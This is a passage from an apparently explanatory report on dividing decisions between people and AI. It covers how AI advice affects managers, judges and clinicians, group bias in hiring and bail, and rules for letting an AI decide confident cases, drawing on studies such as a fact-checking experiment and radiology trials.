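The always biased AI in the last table is an antagonistic AI, one of Athey and colleagues' four types. They suggest that data about the outcomes people dislike could be valuable for training such an AI. Given the numbers above, an owner who cares only about the firm's payoff would want this AI.

It is hard to see how a firm would build such an AI. The firm would need to find options that its manager hates but that barely hurt the firm, so it would have to know his tastes in detail and the value of each applicant. A firm that could value applicants that well would hardly need his research. The manager also has to notice the bias, since it works only through his expectations, and he may then conclude that the software is bad and stop reading its recommendations. In the model, he would still use them when he knew nothing else, but a real manager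 might instead pick someone who looked all right.

The employee might also resign. The model assumes he stays, but a firm that deliberately makes part of someone's job unpleasant should expect to lose people or pay them more to stay.

The ethical objection is stronger. Each biased recommendation that takes effect gives a job to someone the firm knows is not the best applicant, and the person who loses the job is not a party to the agreement between owner and manager. If the manager dislikes a social group, the firm would be choosing applicants by group to provoke him. The firm can also keep people alert by planting errors and paying a bonus for catching them, as described in the previous section, and it can correct those errors before they affect anyone.

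Experiments provide little evidence on this question. Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment spent longer on each application when they had the weaker AI, but that AI was less accurate, and nothing suggests that they disliked its choices.

Unintended antagonism is more plausible. In Athey's example, as Miller reports it, an AI has learned from hiring managers to select people who look like the managers. If the firm retrains it to be unbiased, perhaps by deliberately considering applicants from historically black colleges, the managers no longer like its selections. They start reading all the applications so that they can still argue for the person who looks like them.

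This case falls outside the model's assumptions because the manager now prefers the biased recommendation, but the same formulas apply. Suppose the manager's alignment is only 0.4 and half of the AI's recommendations are his favourites (so ᾱ = 0.4 and β̄ = 1), with b = 0.6, β = 0.5 and E = 0.5 as before. Retraining the AI raises the owner's payoff from 0.37 to 0.46. It also raises the manager's effort from 0.375 to 0.45, but this time the extra effort harms the owner slightly, because the manager's favourites are worth less to the owner than the AI's average advice.

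The owner would get 0.56 by letting the retrained AI decide. The manager's effort would then drop to 0.30, the unintended consequence Athey warns of, but the owner can accept that drop because the manager is so badly aligned.

### How much of the AI's fairness reaches the decision

Whether fairer advice makes decisions fairer depends on how often people follow it and what they do when they don't. Suppose a manager follows the AI in 55 percent of cases and relies on his own research in the rest. Among equally good applicants, both he and the AI favour men by 10 percentage points. If the firm removes the AI's group bias, the gap falls to 4.5 points. If the manager likes the fairer advice less and follows it only 40 percent of the time, the gap is 6 points.

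At one extreme, people follow the AI so closely that their decisions are as fair or unfair as its recommendations. Participants in the résumé experiment by Wilson and colleagues came close to this. Of the five candidates in each set, two were White, two came from one other group and one was unqualified, so anyone who picked three qualified people had to favour one group. A neutral AI recommended one candidate from each of the two groups. A moderately biased AI either copied or reversed the preferences of three real language models, which had favoured White candidates between 61 and 84 percent of the time. A severely biased AI recommended candidates from only one group. The following results are for well-paid jobs.

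| The AI's recommendations | Chance that a participant favoured White candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 75% |
| Only White candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favoured non-White candidates | 25% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% |

Replacing a severely biased AI with a neutral one would remove almost all of the gap. In some conditions, participants still moved towards recommendations they thought were poor. Taking an unconscious bias test before choosing seemed to shift choices by about 13 percent towards candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

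In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Kyra Wilson concluded that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases". The article cites a survey in which 80 percent of organisations using AI hiring tools said they rejected no applicants without human review. If their reviewers behave like the people in the study, that review offers applicants little protection against a biased AI.

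However, the participants had no stake in the choice, since they would never work with the person they picked or be blamed for a bad hire. They also treated the groups equally when they decided without AI, so the experiment can't show how a prejudiced manager would respond to fair advice.

### Kentucky's bail judges

Kentucky gives judges a rating of each arrested person's risk of missing court or being rearrested before trial. The version in use from March 2011 added up points for twelve questions (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*). For example, a new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and not having lived at a verified local address for at least a year added 2. Judges saw whether the total meant low, moderate or high risk, but not the total itself.

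In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges ask for no bail money from anyone at low or moderate risk. About 90 percent of cases fell into those two categories, but in the preceding months judges had released only 32 percent of these defendants without bail money. The recommendation depended only on the score, so Black and white defendants with the same score got the same recommendation.

Albright compared how decisions changed for low- and moderate-risk defendants with how they changed for high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. The share released without bail money rose by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races had fared about equally. Afterwards, white defendants were about 10 points more likely to avoid bail money.

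If judges had followed the recommendation every time, the racial gap across all defendants would have been 3.3 points, because Black defendants had higher scores on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so most of it came from how judges used their discretion. Both groups would have been treated more leniently without that discretion.

Albright found that the recommendation had less effect for Black defendants mostly because the judges who saw more of them responded less to it for everybody, rather than because individual judges followed it less for Black defendants. When she compared defendants who came before the same judge, about three quarters of the racial difference in the effect disappeared, and the rest was not statistically significant. For each 10-percentage-point increase in a judge's share of Black defendants, the judge's response to the recommendation was about 4 points weaker.

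A lenient recommendation lets judges share blame with the legislature. Albright suggests one possible reason for the gap is that judges in more racially mixed places felt the recommendation gave them less political cover. Whatever the reason, training individual judges to treat their own defendants alike would have narrowed this gap only a little, and less than getting courts in different counties to follow the recommendation at similar rates.

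These estimates are less certain than those from an experiment would be. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which they had not been doing in about a fifth of cases, so the recommendation alone may explain somewhat less than the full increase. The race results appear in Albright's March 2024 paper. Albright narrowed the 2025 version to the effect of recommendations on judges in general, and its abstract and conclusion omit the race results.

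According to the American Constitution Society (2018), full compliance with the reform would have raised the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial by 37 percentage points, but the share rose by only 4, from 63 to 67 percent. This figure counts every kind of release, including release after payment, so it is not comparable with Albright's.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's experience shows why simply following a recommendation that treats equal scores equally can also be unfair, although Kentucky's might suggest that people should do so. In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using a risk score to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of prison. Judges kept the final decision and diverted fewer than half of the people for whom the score recommended diversion.

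Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found no sign that racial disparities in sentencing changed statewide, though their estimates could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. But disparities grew in the courts where the risk score had the most influence. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more willing to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores.

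The judges used their discretion very differently for young defendants. Youth strongly predicts reoffending, so the score counted heavily against them, but many judges see youth as a reason for mercy because they think young people are less to blame for what they do.

| Change for young defendants compared with older ones | What happened | If judges had always complied |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of going to jail or prison | 4 points higher | 15 points higher |
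| Length of sentence | 12% longer | 53% longer |

Whether the judges were misaligned here depends on what the public wants from a sentence. If it wants only to prevent crime, the judges gave up some safety to follow their own values. If it also wants punishment to reflect blame, the judges were considering a part of the public's objective that the score left out. Long-standing practice favours the second reading. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict compliance would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences.

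Judges' freedom to override the recommendation protected young defendants but, in some courts, left Black defendants worse off. Making overrides harder would reduce both effects. An organisation that knows which overrides it approves of could build those into the recommendation, for example by leaving age out of the score, and then limit the rest. Virginia's score would predict less well without age, but judges were already disregarding much of that information.

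### Training an AI to look beyond the usual applicants

An AI may have a group bias because its data include too few people from some groups. A standard hiring algorithm learns which kinds of applicants succeeded in the past and recommends more of them, so it gets no information about the other kinds.

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, built an algorithm that seeks information about applicants whose prospects are uncertain. For each applicant, it estimates the chance that the firm would hire them after an interview, along with a plausible range for that chance. It then ranks applicants by the top of the range. Suppose two applicants each have an estimated chance of 20 percent. The first resembles thousands of earlier applicants, so the range is 18 to 22 percent. The second has an unusual background, so the range is 10 to 30 percent. A standard algorithm would rate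 them equally, but this one ranks the second higher. After the interview, it adds the result to its data, which reduces the uncertainty about the next applicant with a similar background.

Li and colleagues tested both kinds of algorithm on a Fortune 500 company's records of applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science.

| Who chose applicants for interview | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Share of those chosen whom the firm would hire |
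|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

Both algorithms picked better applicants than the recruiters did by this measure. Compared with the recruiters, the standard algorithm more than halved the Black and Hispanic share of those picked, while the exploring algorithm more than doubled it. The exploring algorithm still raised that share when Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and gender from it, so a firm can get much of the benefit without treating applicants differently by group.

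The comparison also shows that the two meanings of bias differ. The exploring algorithm sometimes passes over the applicant who looks best on current evidence, so its hiring rate is 5 points lower than the standard algorithm's. It is slightly more biased in the model's sense, but it gives far more interviews to groups the standard algorithm neglects.

The hiring rates are estimates because the firm never interviewed many of the people the algorithms chose. Li and colleagues estimated these people's chances of being hired from similar applicants whom the firm did interview. Being hired also reflects the opinions of the firm's interviewers, who may have biases too. Among the few employees with performance ratings, those the algorithms scored highly had better ratings and more promotions than those scored highly by a model that imitated the recruiters.

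Nobody could overrule the algorithms in this test, and that matters more for an exploring AI than for most AI. An exploring AI recommends some applicants precisely because it has little data on them, and those may be the recommendations a manager feels most justified in overriding. If managers always override them, the AI never gets the data that exploring was meant to provide, and the firm has a slightly less accurate AI without any benefit. A firm that keeps managers in charge would have to make sure that at least some of these applicants got an interview.

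### Language models as recruiters

Many firms now screen applicants with general-purpose language models that were not trained on the firm's own hiring records. The direction of these models' group bias has changed within a few years. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026, giving each one 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs. The applications in each pair differed only in the name, with one typical of Black Americans and the other of white Americans, and the model had to answer yes or no to a phone interview.

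The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white names over Black names by 2.12 percentage points. Every later model either treated the names about equally or favoured Black names, with the largest gap, 3.01 points, in a small model from Meta. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

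Gao and colleagues think that changes in how developers train models to behave well first overcorrected the old bias and then moved models towards neutrality, but they did not test this explanation. Whatever the cause, an upgrade can reverse the direction of an AI's group bias without anybody at the firm having asked for a change, so a test of last year's model is weak evidence about this year's.

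The gaps also depend on the test. Gao and colleagues asked for one-word answers about one applicant at a time and switched off the newer OpenAI models' step-by-step reasoning. The models that Wilson and colleagues copied ranked many résumés against each other, and favoured White candidates far more heavily. The two studies used different models as well as different methods, but ranking can turn a tiny difference in scores into a large difference in who reaches the top tenth. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports that, in tests of language models' decisions, the design of the test affects the results about as much as demographic bias does. A firm should therefore test its AI on the kind of applications it receives, with the instructions it uses in practice.

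### When both the person and the AI are biased

An owner can rarely choose an unbiased decision-maker, so the useful comparison is between the AI's group bias and that of the people who would otherwise decide. In hiring, the two can be similar in size. Gao and colleagues cite a field experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Employers contacted applicants with white names 1.6 percentage points more often than comparable applicants with Black names. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap was slightly larger. Most of the newer models have smaller gaps, and those that are statistically significant favour Black names.

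Bias differs widely between employers and between managers, so a firm can't infer its own staff's bias from an average. It can measure an AI's bias more easily, by showing the AI the same application twice under different names. Judging by how often GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers within a pair, about a thousand pairs would usually be enough to detect a gap as large as that model's, which was 2 points. A hiring manager would soon notice the repeated applications, and may not make enough decisions in a whole career for a reliable estimate.

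Researchers can sometimes measure people's bias from ordinary records. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* defines discrimination as the difference in a judge's release rates for white and Black defendants who are equally likely to commit misconduct. Such methods need many decisions, and usually need cases to be assigned to decision-makers partly by chance. Courts often meet these conditions, but firms seldom do.

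Bias is also harder to correct in people than in an AI. Li and colleagues note that exercises to reduce bias have worked in laboratories, but that there is less evidence they work in real organisations, and that adding women to recruiting committees has sometimes hurt female applicants. A firm can retrain an AI, change its instructions or replace it, then run the same test the next day. An unfair AI has this advantage over an unfair manager only if the firm has enough access to test it and is willing to act on the results.

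A biased AI may even be worse than a prejudiced manager, because its bias spreads further. The manager affects the people who apply to him, and they can try elsewhere. If many employers use the same biased tool, an applicant may meet the same bias at each of them. Gao and colleagues report that Workday, whose software many large American companies use, must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

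Keeping a person in charge doesn't reliably correct the AI's bias. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a Brookings piece by the researchers behind the résumé experiment, argues that human-in-the-loop policies fall short because people can't adequately spot and correct the bias. The person helps most when the bias is visible and they have reason to resist it. A subtle bias spread over hundreds of reasonable-looking recommendations is easier to find by testing the AI than by reviewing any single decision.

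If a firm tests its AI and finds a small gap, managers' overrides may be the greater risk. The firm can use its existing records to compare how often managers reject applicants from different groups who had the same score. It should make this comparison across the whole firm as well as for each manager, because in Kentucky most of the gap appeared only between judges. If the overrides favour one group and the people hired through them do no better, the firm has good reason to restrict overrides. If the AI's gap is larger, restricting overrides would preserve that gap, so the firm should fix the AI first.

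## Dividing decisions between the person and the AI case by case

An organisation can divide its decisions between people and an AI. Under *selective automation*, the AI decides the cases where it is confident and a person decides the rest. Allegheny County's screening of child maltreatment reports already works partly this way. Dividing the cases is attractive because a person advised by an AI often decides less well than the better of the two would alone.

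### How well people decide with an AI's advice

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people performed alone, an AI performed alone, and the two performed together. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Because the experiments measured performance in different ways, the researchers expressed every difference in standard deviations. People performed 0.64 standard deviations better with the AI than without it, but the combination performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

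How well people and the AI performed together depended heavily on which was better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination fell 0.54 standard deviations short of the AI. One group of researchers found both patterns using the same interface and an equally accurate AI.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
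|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves, though they did not test this. Based on these figures, people should make the final decisions about the birds and the AI should make those about the reviews.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The 420 papers hardly overlap with the earlier ones, but the pattern is the same. AI improved people's performance by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person and the AI alone. Combinations did better where people and the AI handled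 different parts of the task, but those experiments may have differed in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that dividing the work helps. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned separate parts of the task to people and the AI in advance.

Medical trials give similar results. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complicated written cases. Their median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a later trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the AI each formed an opinion before the AI wrote a comparison of the two. Clinicians scored 82 percent if they went first and 85 percent if the AI did, compared with 75 percent using ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90 percent, but its lead over the assisted clinicians could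 be due to chance. The way an AI presents its advice may therefore matter a lot. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a language model's standard answers did not significantly improve physicians' accuracy, but the format of the advice had a large effect.

People still have useful knowledge to add. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI models. Groups that included both were more accurate than people or AI models alone, because the two made different mistakes. Much of people's useful knowledge seems to be lost when one person has to weigh the AI's opinion against their own.

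### Two ways of giving the AI too little weight

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested how 227 professional radiologists weighed an AI's predictions against their own judgment when diagnosing chest X-rays. The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78 percent of the radiologists, yet seeing them did not improve diagnoses on average. The radiologists moved towards the AI's predictions, which improved their diagnoses when the AI was very confident and worsened them when it was uncertain. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI lacked, did improve diagnoses. The study measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced specialists, because most of the conditions they were diagnosing have no definitive test.

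To see what goes wrong, suppose that a patient is as likely to have a condition as not before anyone looks at the X-ray. The AI's evidence alone implies a probability of 90 percent, and the radiologist's own evidence alone implies 20 percent. If the two are independent, the right way to combine them is to multiply the odds. Odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 4 give 9 to 4, or 69 percent. People depart from this by giving one source or the other the wrong weight:

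log-odds of the final judgement = b × log-odds from the AI + c × log-odds from one's own evidence

Someone who combines the evidence correctly has b = c = 1. The table uses weights that researchers estimated for the radiologists and for amateurs in the fact-checking experiment described below.

| | Weight on the AI, b | Weight on own evidence, c | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weights | 1 | 1 | 69% |
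| Radiologists | 0.26 | 0.87 | 35% |
| Amateur fact-checkers | 0.8 | 1.6 | 39% |

The radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. The fact-checkers treated the AI's evidence nearly correctly but were much too confident in their own evidence. Both groups would reach the wrong conclusion in this example. When the two answers start out equally likely, a yes-or-no choice depends only on the ratio of b to c, so an owner who sees only people's decisions can't tell which mistake they are making. But the remedies differ, because evidence of the AI's accuracy should help someone who distrusts it, while an overconfident person needs to see their own mistakes.

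The fact-checking researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves but are more open to advice. Overconfidence and distrust of advice can also occur together. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found in an experiment that people gave the AI more weight if they thought it was accurate and less if they were confident in their first judgement.

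A radiologist who gives the AI's prediction too little weight wastes some of its information, but Agarwal and colleagues show that this mistake alone can't make the radiologist do worse than they would without AI. The harm comes from also treating the prediction as independent of the radiologist's own reading, when both are based on the same X-ray. A radiologist who notices a faint shadow and then sees that the AI has flagged the patient may count the shadow twice. Given these mistakes, the researchers calculate that most patients should go either to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction or to the AI alone. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more patients would go to a radiologist with AI assistance.

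### A rule for dividing the cases

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal and colleagues turn this idea into a general rule for decisions with two possible answers, such as whether a statement is true or false. The AI gives a probability x that the statement is true. These probabilities must be *calibrated*, which means, for example, that 70 percent of the statements it rates at 70 percent are true.

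If the AI decides, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Let V(x) be the chance that a person who sees the probability x gets the answer right. The AI should then decide wherever

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

V(x) already includes the effects of the person's knowledge, effort and overconfidence. A designer can therefore apply the rule without knowing why people do well or badly, as long as their accuracy depends only on the probability they see and not, for example, on how the AI words its advice.

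A person who reasoned perfectly and wanted the right answer would never do worse than max(x, 1 − x), even if they made no effort, because they could always copy the AI. When both sides want the same thing, the case for letting the AI decide therefore rests on people's errors of judgement. In Athey and colleagues' case for AI authority, the manager instead reasons correctly but wants to hire his own favourite.

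### The fact-checking experiment

The researchers estimated V(x) in July 2024 with 1,501 American adults, who each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. About 65 percent of the statements were true. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and greater accuracy raised their chance of winning another $20. For every statement, they saw a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. They could also search the web, which the AI could not.

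| AI's probability that the statement is true | Correct if the AI decides | Correct if a person decides, V(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 65% | 65% | 67% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when its predicted probability was between about 0.33 and 0.69, where it was unsure, and worse outside that range, where it was confident. People should therefore decide the cases within that range, and the AI should decide the rest.

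In September 2024, the researchers tested five arrangements on new participants, who made 80,000 judgements. The table compares the results with the predictions from the first stage. The researchers didn't need to test full automation, because its accuracy depends only on the AI.

| Who decides | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
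| AI when confident, otherwise people who don't see its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People always, seeing the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People always, seeing one of three levels of probability | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI always | 73.3% | n/a |
| People always, without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. Dividing the cases was the most accurate arrangement by a small margin. In 1,000 statements, it produced about 16 more correct answers than the AI alone and 26 more than people who decided everything with the AI's help. It also cut the time people spent by more than half, from an average of 45 seconds per statement to 20, counting the statements they never saw.

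Once the AI had taken the cases it was confident about, showing people its probabilities for the rest made no significant difference, because an unsure AI's probabilities carry little information. Nearly all the benefit came from sending each case to the right decision-maker rather than having people and the AI work on it together. The AI's advice helped only when people had to decide every case, raising accuracy by 3.5 points.

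Vaguer advice would have made these decisions worse, although the theories of lost effort in an earlier section raise the possibility that it helps by keeping people working. Participants did spend about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it gave even odds. But suppose the AI gives half the statements a 24 percent probability of being true and the other half 81 percent. People who see these figures get about 76 percent right. If they were told only the average, about 52 percent, they would get roughly 63 percent right.

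The lost effort mattered so little because it barely affected the accuracy of participants' own evidence. The researchers estimate that seeing the AI's probabilities lowered that accuracy by only 0.1 points overall, and by 2.7 points for statements that the AI rated very likely to be false. Overconfidence reduced accuracy more, and 29 percent of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. Correcting their overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their slight neglect of the AI would have added only 0.1.

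### What happens when the AI improves

V(x) describes people, so the researchers could estimate the effect of a better AI without recruiting anyone new. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, for probabilities for 5,000 of the statements and let it search the web.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, seeing the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
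| Best division | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With GPT-4o, people who decided everything would make 16 more mistakes per 1,000 statements than the best division of decisions between people and the AI would. With Sol, they would make 37 more, because they would overrule a much better AI. Where the law bars automated decisions, the ban would lead to these extra mistakes on a task like this one, and people would also spend time making the decisions.

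People now contribute very little. The best division still gives them 139 of every 1,000 statements, but they would judge most of these only slightly better than Sol, so their work would prevent a net three or four mistakes. At about 45 seconds a statement, preventing each mistake takes roughly half an hour of work. A newspaper might think this worthwhile for a front-page claim, but a platform that checks millions of posts probably would not.

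The figures for people working with Sol are projections from the 2024 participants. They assume that people react the same way to a probability of 90 percent whichever AI produced it. People who know how good recent models are might follow them more closely, and human decisions would then reduce accuracy less than the table shows. On the other hand, the statements that are still difficult for Sol may also be harder for people than those that were difficult for GPT-4o.

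Some of Sol's apparent mistakes come from faults in the answer key. The researchers checked 20 cases where Sol disagreed with the key and found that the key was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. Sol's true accuracy is therefore higher than the measured 86.4 percent, and people's is probably higher than measured too.

Cost can justify keeping people involved in a task even when accuracy doesn't. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, point out that raising an AI from good to nearly perfect can cost far more than making it good, so it is often cheapest to have the AI do part of a task and pay people to do the rest. For tasks that involve interpreting images, they estimate that individual firms would find it worthwhile to automate work accounting for about 11 percent of the pay, mostly by automating tasks partially. The share rises sharply when many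 firms share the cost of one system, as they do with general-purpose language models.

### Applying the rule to other decisions

Fact-checking suits the rule unusually well because someone can look up the right answers, which let the researchers calibrate the AI and measure V(x). If an AI gives a probability of 90 percent to statements that are true only 60 percent of the time, the rule wrongly lets it decide. The AI would get 60 percent of them right, while people who saw the correct probability would get about 65 percent. A hiring firm rarely has the data to notice that its AI is miscalibrated.

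The participants also had no reason to prefer a wrong answer, except to avoid the effort of finding the right one. The researchers used politically neutral statements and left people with their own aims to future work. In principle, V(x) can account for such aims if it measures success by what the principal wants. A manager who favours friends would have a lower V(x), so the AI would decide more of the cases. But a firm would need a separate estimate for each kind of manager, and managers' favouritism may depend on who has applied as much as on the AI's probability.

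Finally, the participants were amateurs who had a search engine. Professionals who know things that nobody has recorded should have a higher V(x) and keep a wider range of cases. But the radiologists were professionals, and dividing cases between them and the AI still looked better than giving them AI assistance.

### When the person and the AI know the same things

If a person and the AI rely on the same evidence, the person's accuracy may depend on more than the AI's probability. This was a minor problem in the fact-checking experiment, because the correlation between participants' unaided judgements and the AI's was 0.2 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. In other fields the overlap is much greater. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when people ignore this overlap.

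In the model, the person and the AI have each seen some of the many small clues about an unknown quantity. The *overlap*, λ (lambda), is the share of the AI's clues that the person has also seen. The person knows how good the AI is but treats its estimate as entirely new evidence, and so counts the shared clues twice.

Let P be the amount of information in the person's clues, A the amount in the AI's, and K the amount that everyone had beforehand. The model's formulas imply that the AI's advice improves the person's decisions only if

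A > (2λ − 1)(K + P)

If the person already has fewer than half of the AI's clues, the right-hand side is negative and even a weak AI helps. With more overlap, a weak AI does harm, because it adds little new evidence and leads the person to count old evidence twice. The table shows who should decide as the AI improves when P and K are equal.

| Overlap | Person without the AI | Person with the AI | AI alone |
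|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Never | Until the AI has 2.6 times the person's information | After that |
| 60% | Until the AI has 0.4 times the person's information | From 0.4 to 1.2 times | After that |
| 90% | Until the AI has as much information as the person | Never | After that |

At an overlap of 90 percent, the firm should move straight from the person alone to the AI alone. At 25 percent, it benefits from using both for a long time. Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap in a given field stays roughly constant as AI improves, as long as the AI draws on the same sources. They conclude that automation will eventually be the better choice if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. But that requires the AI to have access to enough evidence. If much of what matters comes out only in unrecorded conversation, the AI may never have 2.6 times as much information as an interviewer.

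The same paper gives an example of what a firm loses by dividing cases. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI, working from different evidence, each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. If one flags a patient and the other's assessment is unknown, the chance that the patient is ill is 6.5 percent. If both flag the patient, the chance is 83 percent. Suppose that treatment is justified only when the chance is above one half. If each patient went to either the doctor or the AI, a flag would never justify treatment. If both assessed every patient, about half of the people with the disease could be treated.

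### How people handle the cases left to them

Dividing the cases works as planned only if people decide their share as well as expected. Simulations often assume that when an AI declines to give an opinion, people decide as they would have without the AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians who treated hospital patients in written cases. The patients were short of breath, which could be from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. An AI scored the likelihood of each cause. For one group of clinicians, the researchers replaced scores that were nearly all wrong with a message that the model "defers to you".

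| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong AI score shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI score withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the AI's wrong scores kept clinicians from giving more unneeded treatments, but they still missed as many needed ones as when the scores were shown. They may have taken a missing score as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although they had all confirmed beforehand that it was not. The AI also still showed scores for the other possible causes, which may have drawn their attention. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 among those who had, but the study was too small to compare these groups reliably.

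The fact-checkers who got cases without the AI's probabilities did about as well as predicted, but they had been told what share of the statements left to them were true, and the AI's assessment of the whole case was hidden from them. Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that a hospital should measure how doctors decide the cases an AI hands over, rather than rely on how they decided before the hospital had the AI.

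### When one kind of mistake is much worse

Missing a needed treatment can do more harm than giving an unneeded one, but the simple version of the rule treats all mistakes alike. In breast screening, for example, more than 99 percent of mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*. An AI that cleared every woman would be right more than 99 percent of the time but would miss every cancer. The paper proposes that the AI clear only mammograms with extremely low risk, which radiologists would then not have to read.

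The rule still works if it compares expected harm instead of accuracy. Suppose that missing a cancer is as bad as 500 unnecessary recalls, and that a radiologist finds 80 percent of cancers and recalls 1.5 percent of healthy women. If the chance of cancer is x, letting the AI clear the mammogram without the radiologist adds expected harm equal to 0.8 × 500 × x = 400x unnecessary recalls and avoids about 0.015. The AI should then clear only mammograms with a risk below about 1 in 27,000. If saving the radiologist's time on each mammogram is worth as much as avoiding a tenth of an unnecessary recall, the cut-off rises to about 1 in 3,500, so the benefit of automation in this example comes mainly from saving time.

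Screening programmes have tested a more cautious division, in which the AI's score determines how many people read a mammogram. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* summarises Sweden's MASAI trial, in which about 90 percent of mammograms went to one radiologist with AI support instead of the usual two. This cut the reading workload by 44.3 percent. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under the usual system, and the rate of false alarms was the same.

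*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* modelled similar divisions. The one that saved the most work, 44 percent, would have missed one cancer that two readers found. A more careful version would have saved 37 percent and missed none. In all these arrangements a person still reads every mammogram, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if nobody did.

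### When the person chooses what to hand over

In the arrangements described so far, the organisation decides which cases go to the AI. Often the person using the AI decides, for example when someone asks an AI agent to book a flight and doesn't check the result. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the person decides, the AI that performs best on its own may be the wrong one to build.

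Suppose a booking agent follows the market but can't tell private trips from business trips, which are equally common. One day, the right price limit is £300 for a private trip and £700 for a business trip. An agent designed to do well on average sets the limit at £500 and is wrong by £200 every time. Its user knows her employer's rules and sets the right limit for business trips herself. For private trips, she would be wrong by £150, which is still less than the agent's error, so she never uses the agent.

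An agent that always set the limit at £300 would have a higher average squared error, the measure Greenwood and colleagues use, if it booked every trip. But it would be exactly right for private trips, so the user would hand those over and keep the business trips, and every booking would have the right limit. A designer can't find this agent by testing the AI alone, because they also need to know which cases people will keep, and that changes whenever the AI does. Greenwood and colleagues prove that finding the best agent is computationally hard in general. In their simulations, repeatedly retraining the agent on the cases people handed over often worked well, but it did not always find the best design.

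## Testing whether the AI is reliable enough to decide

Every cut-off for human authority depends on how often the AI is right. The fact-checking researchers could look up the right answers, but a court, bank or hiring firm usually can't, because its own decisions determine which outcomes it sees.

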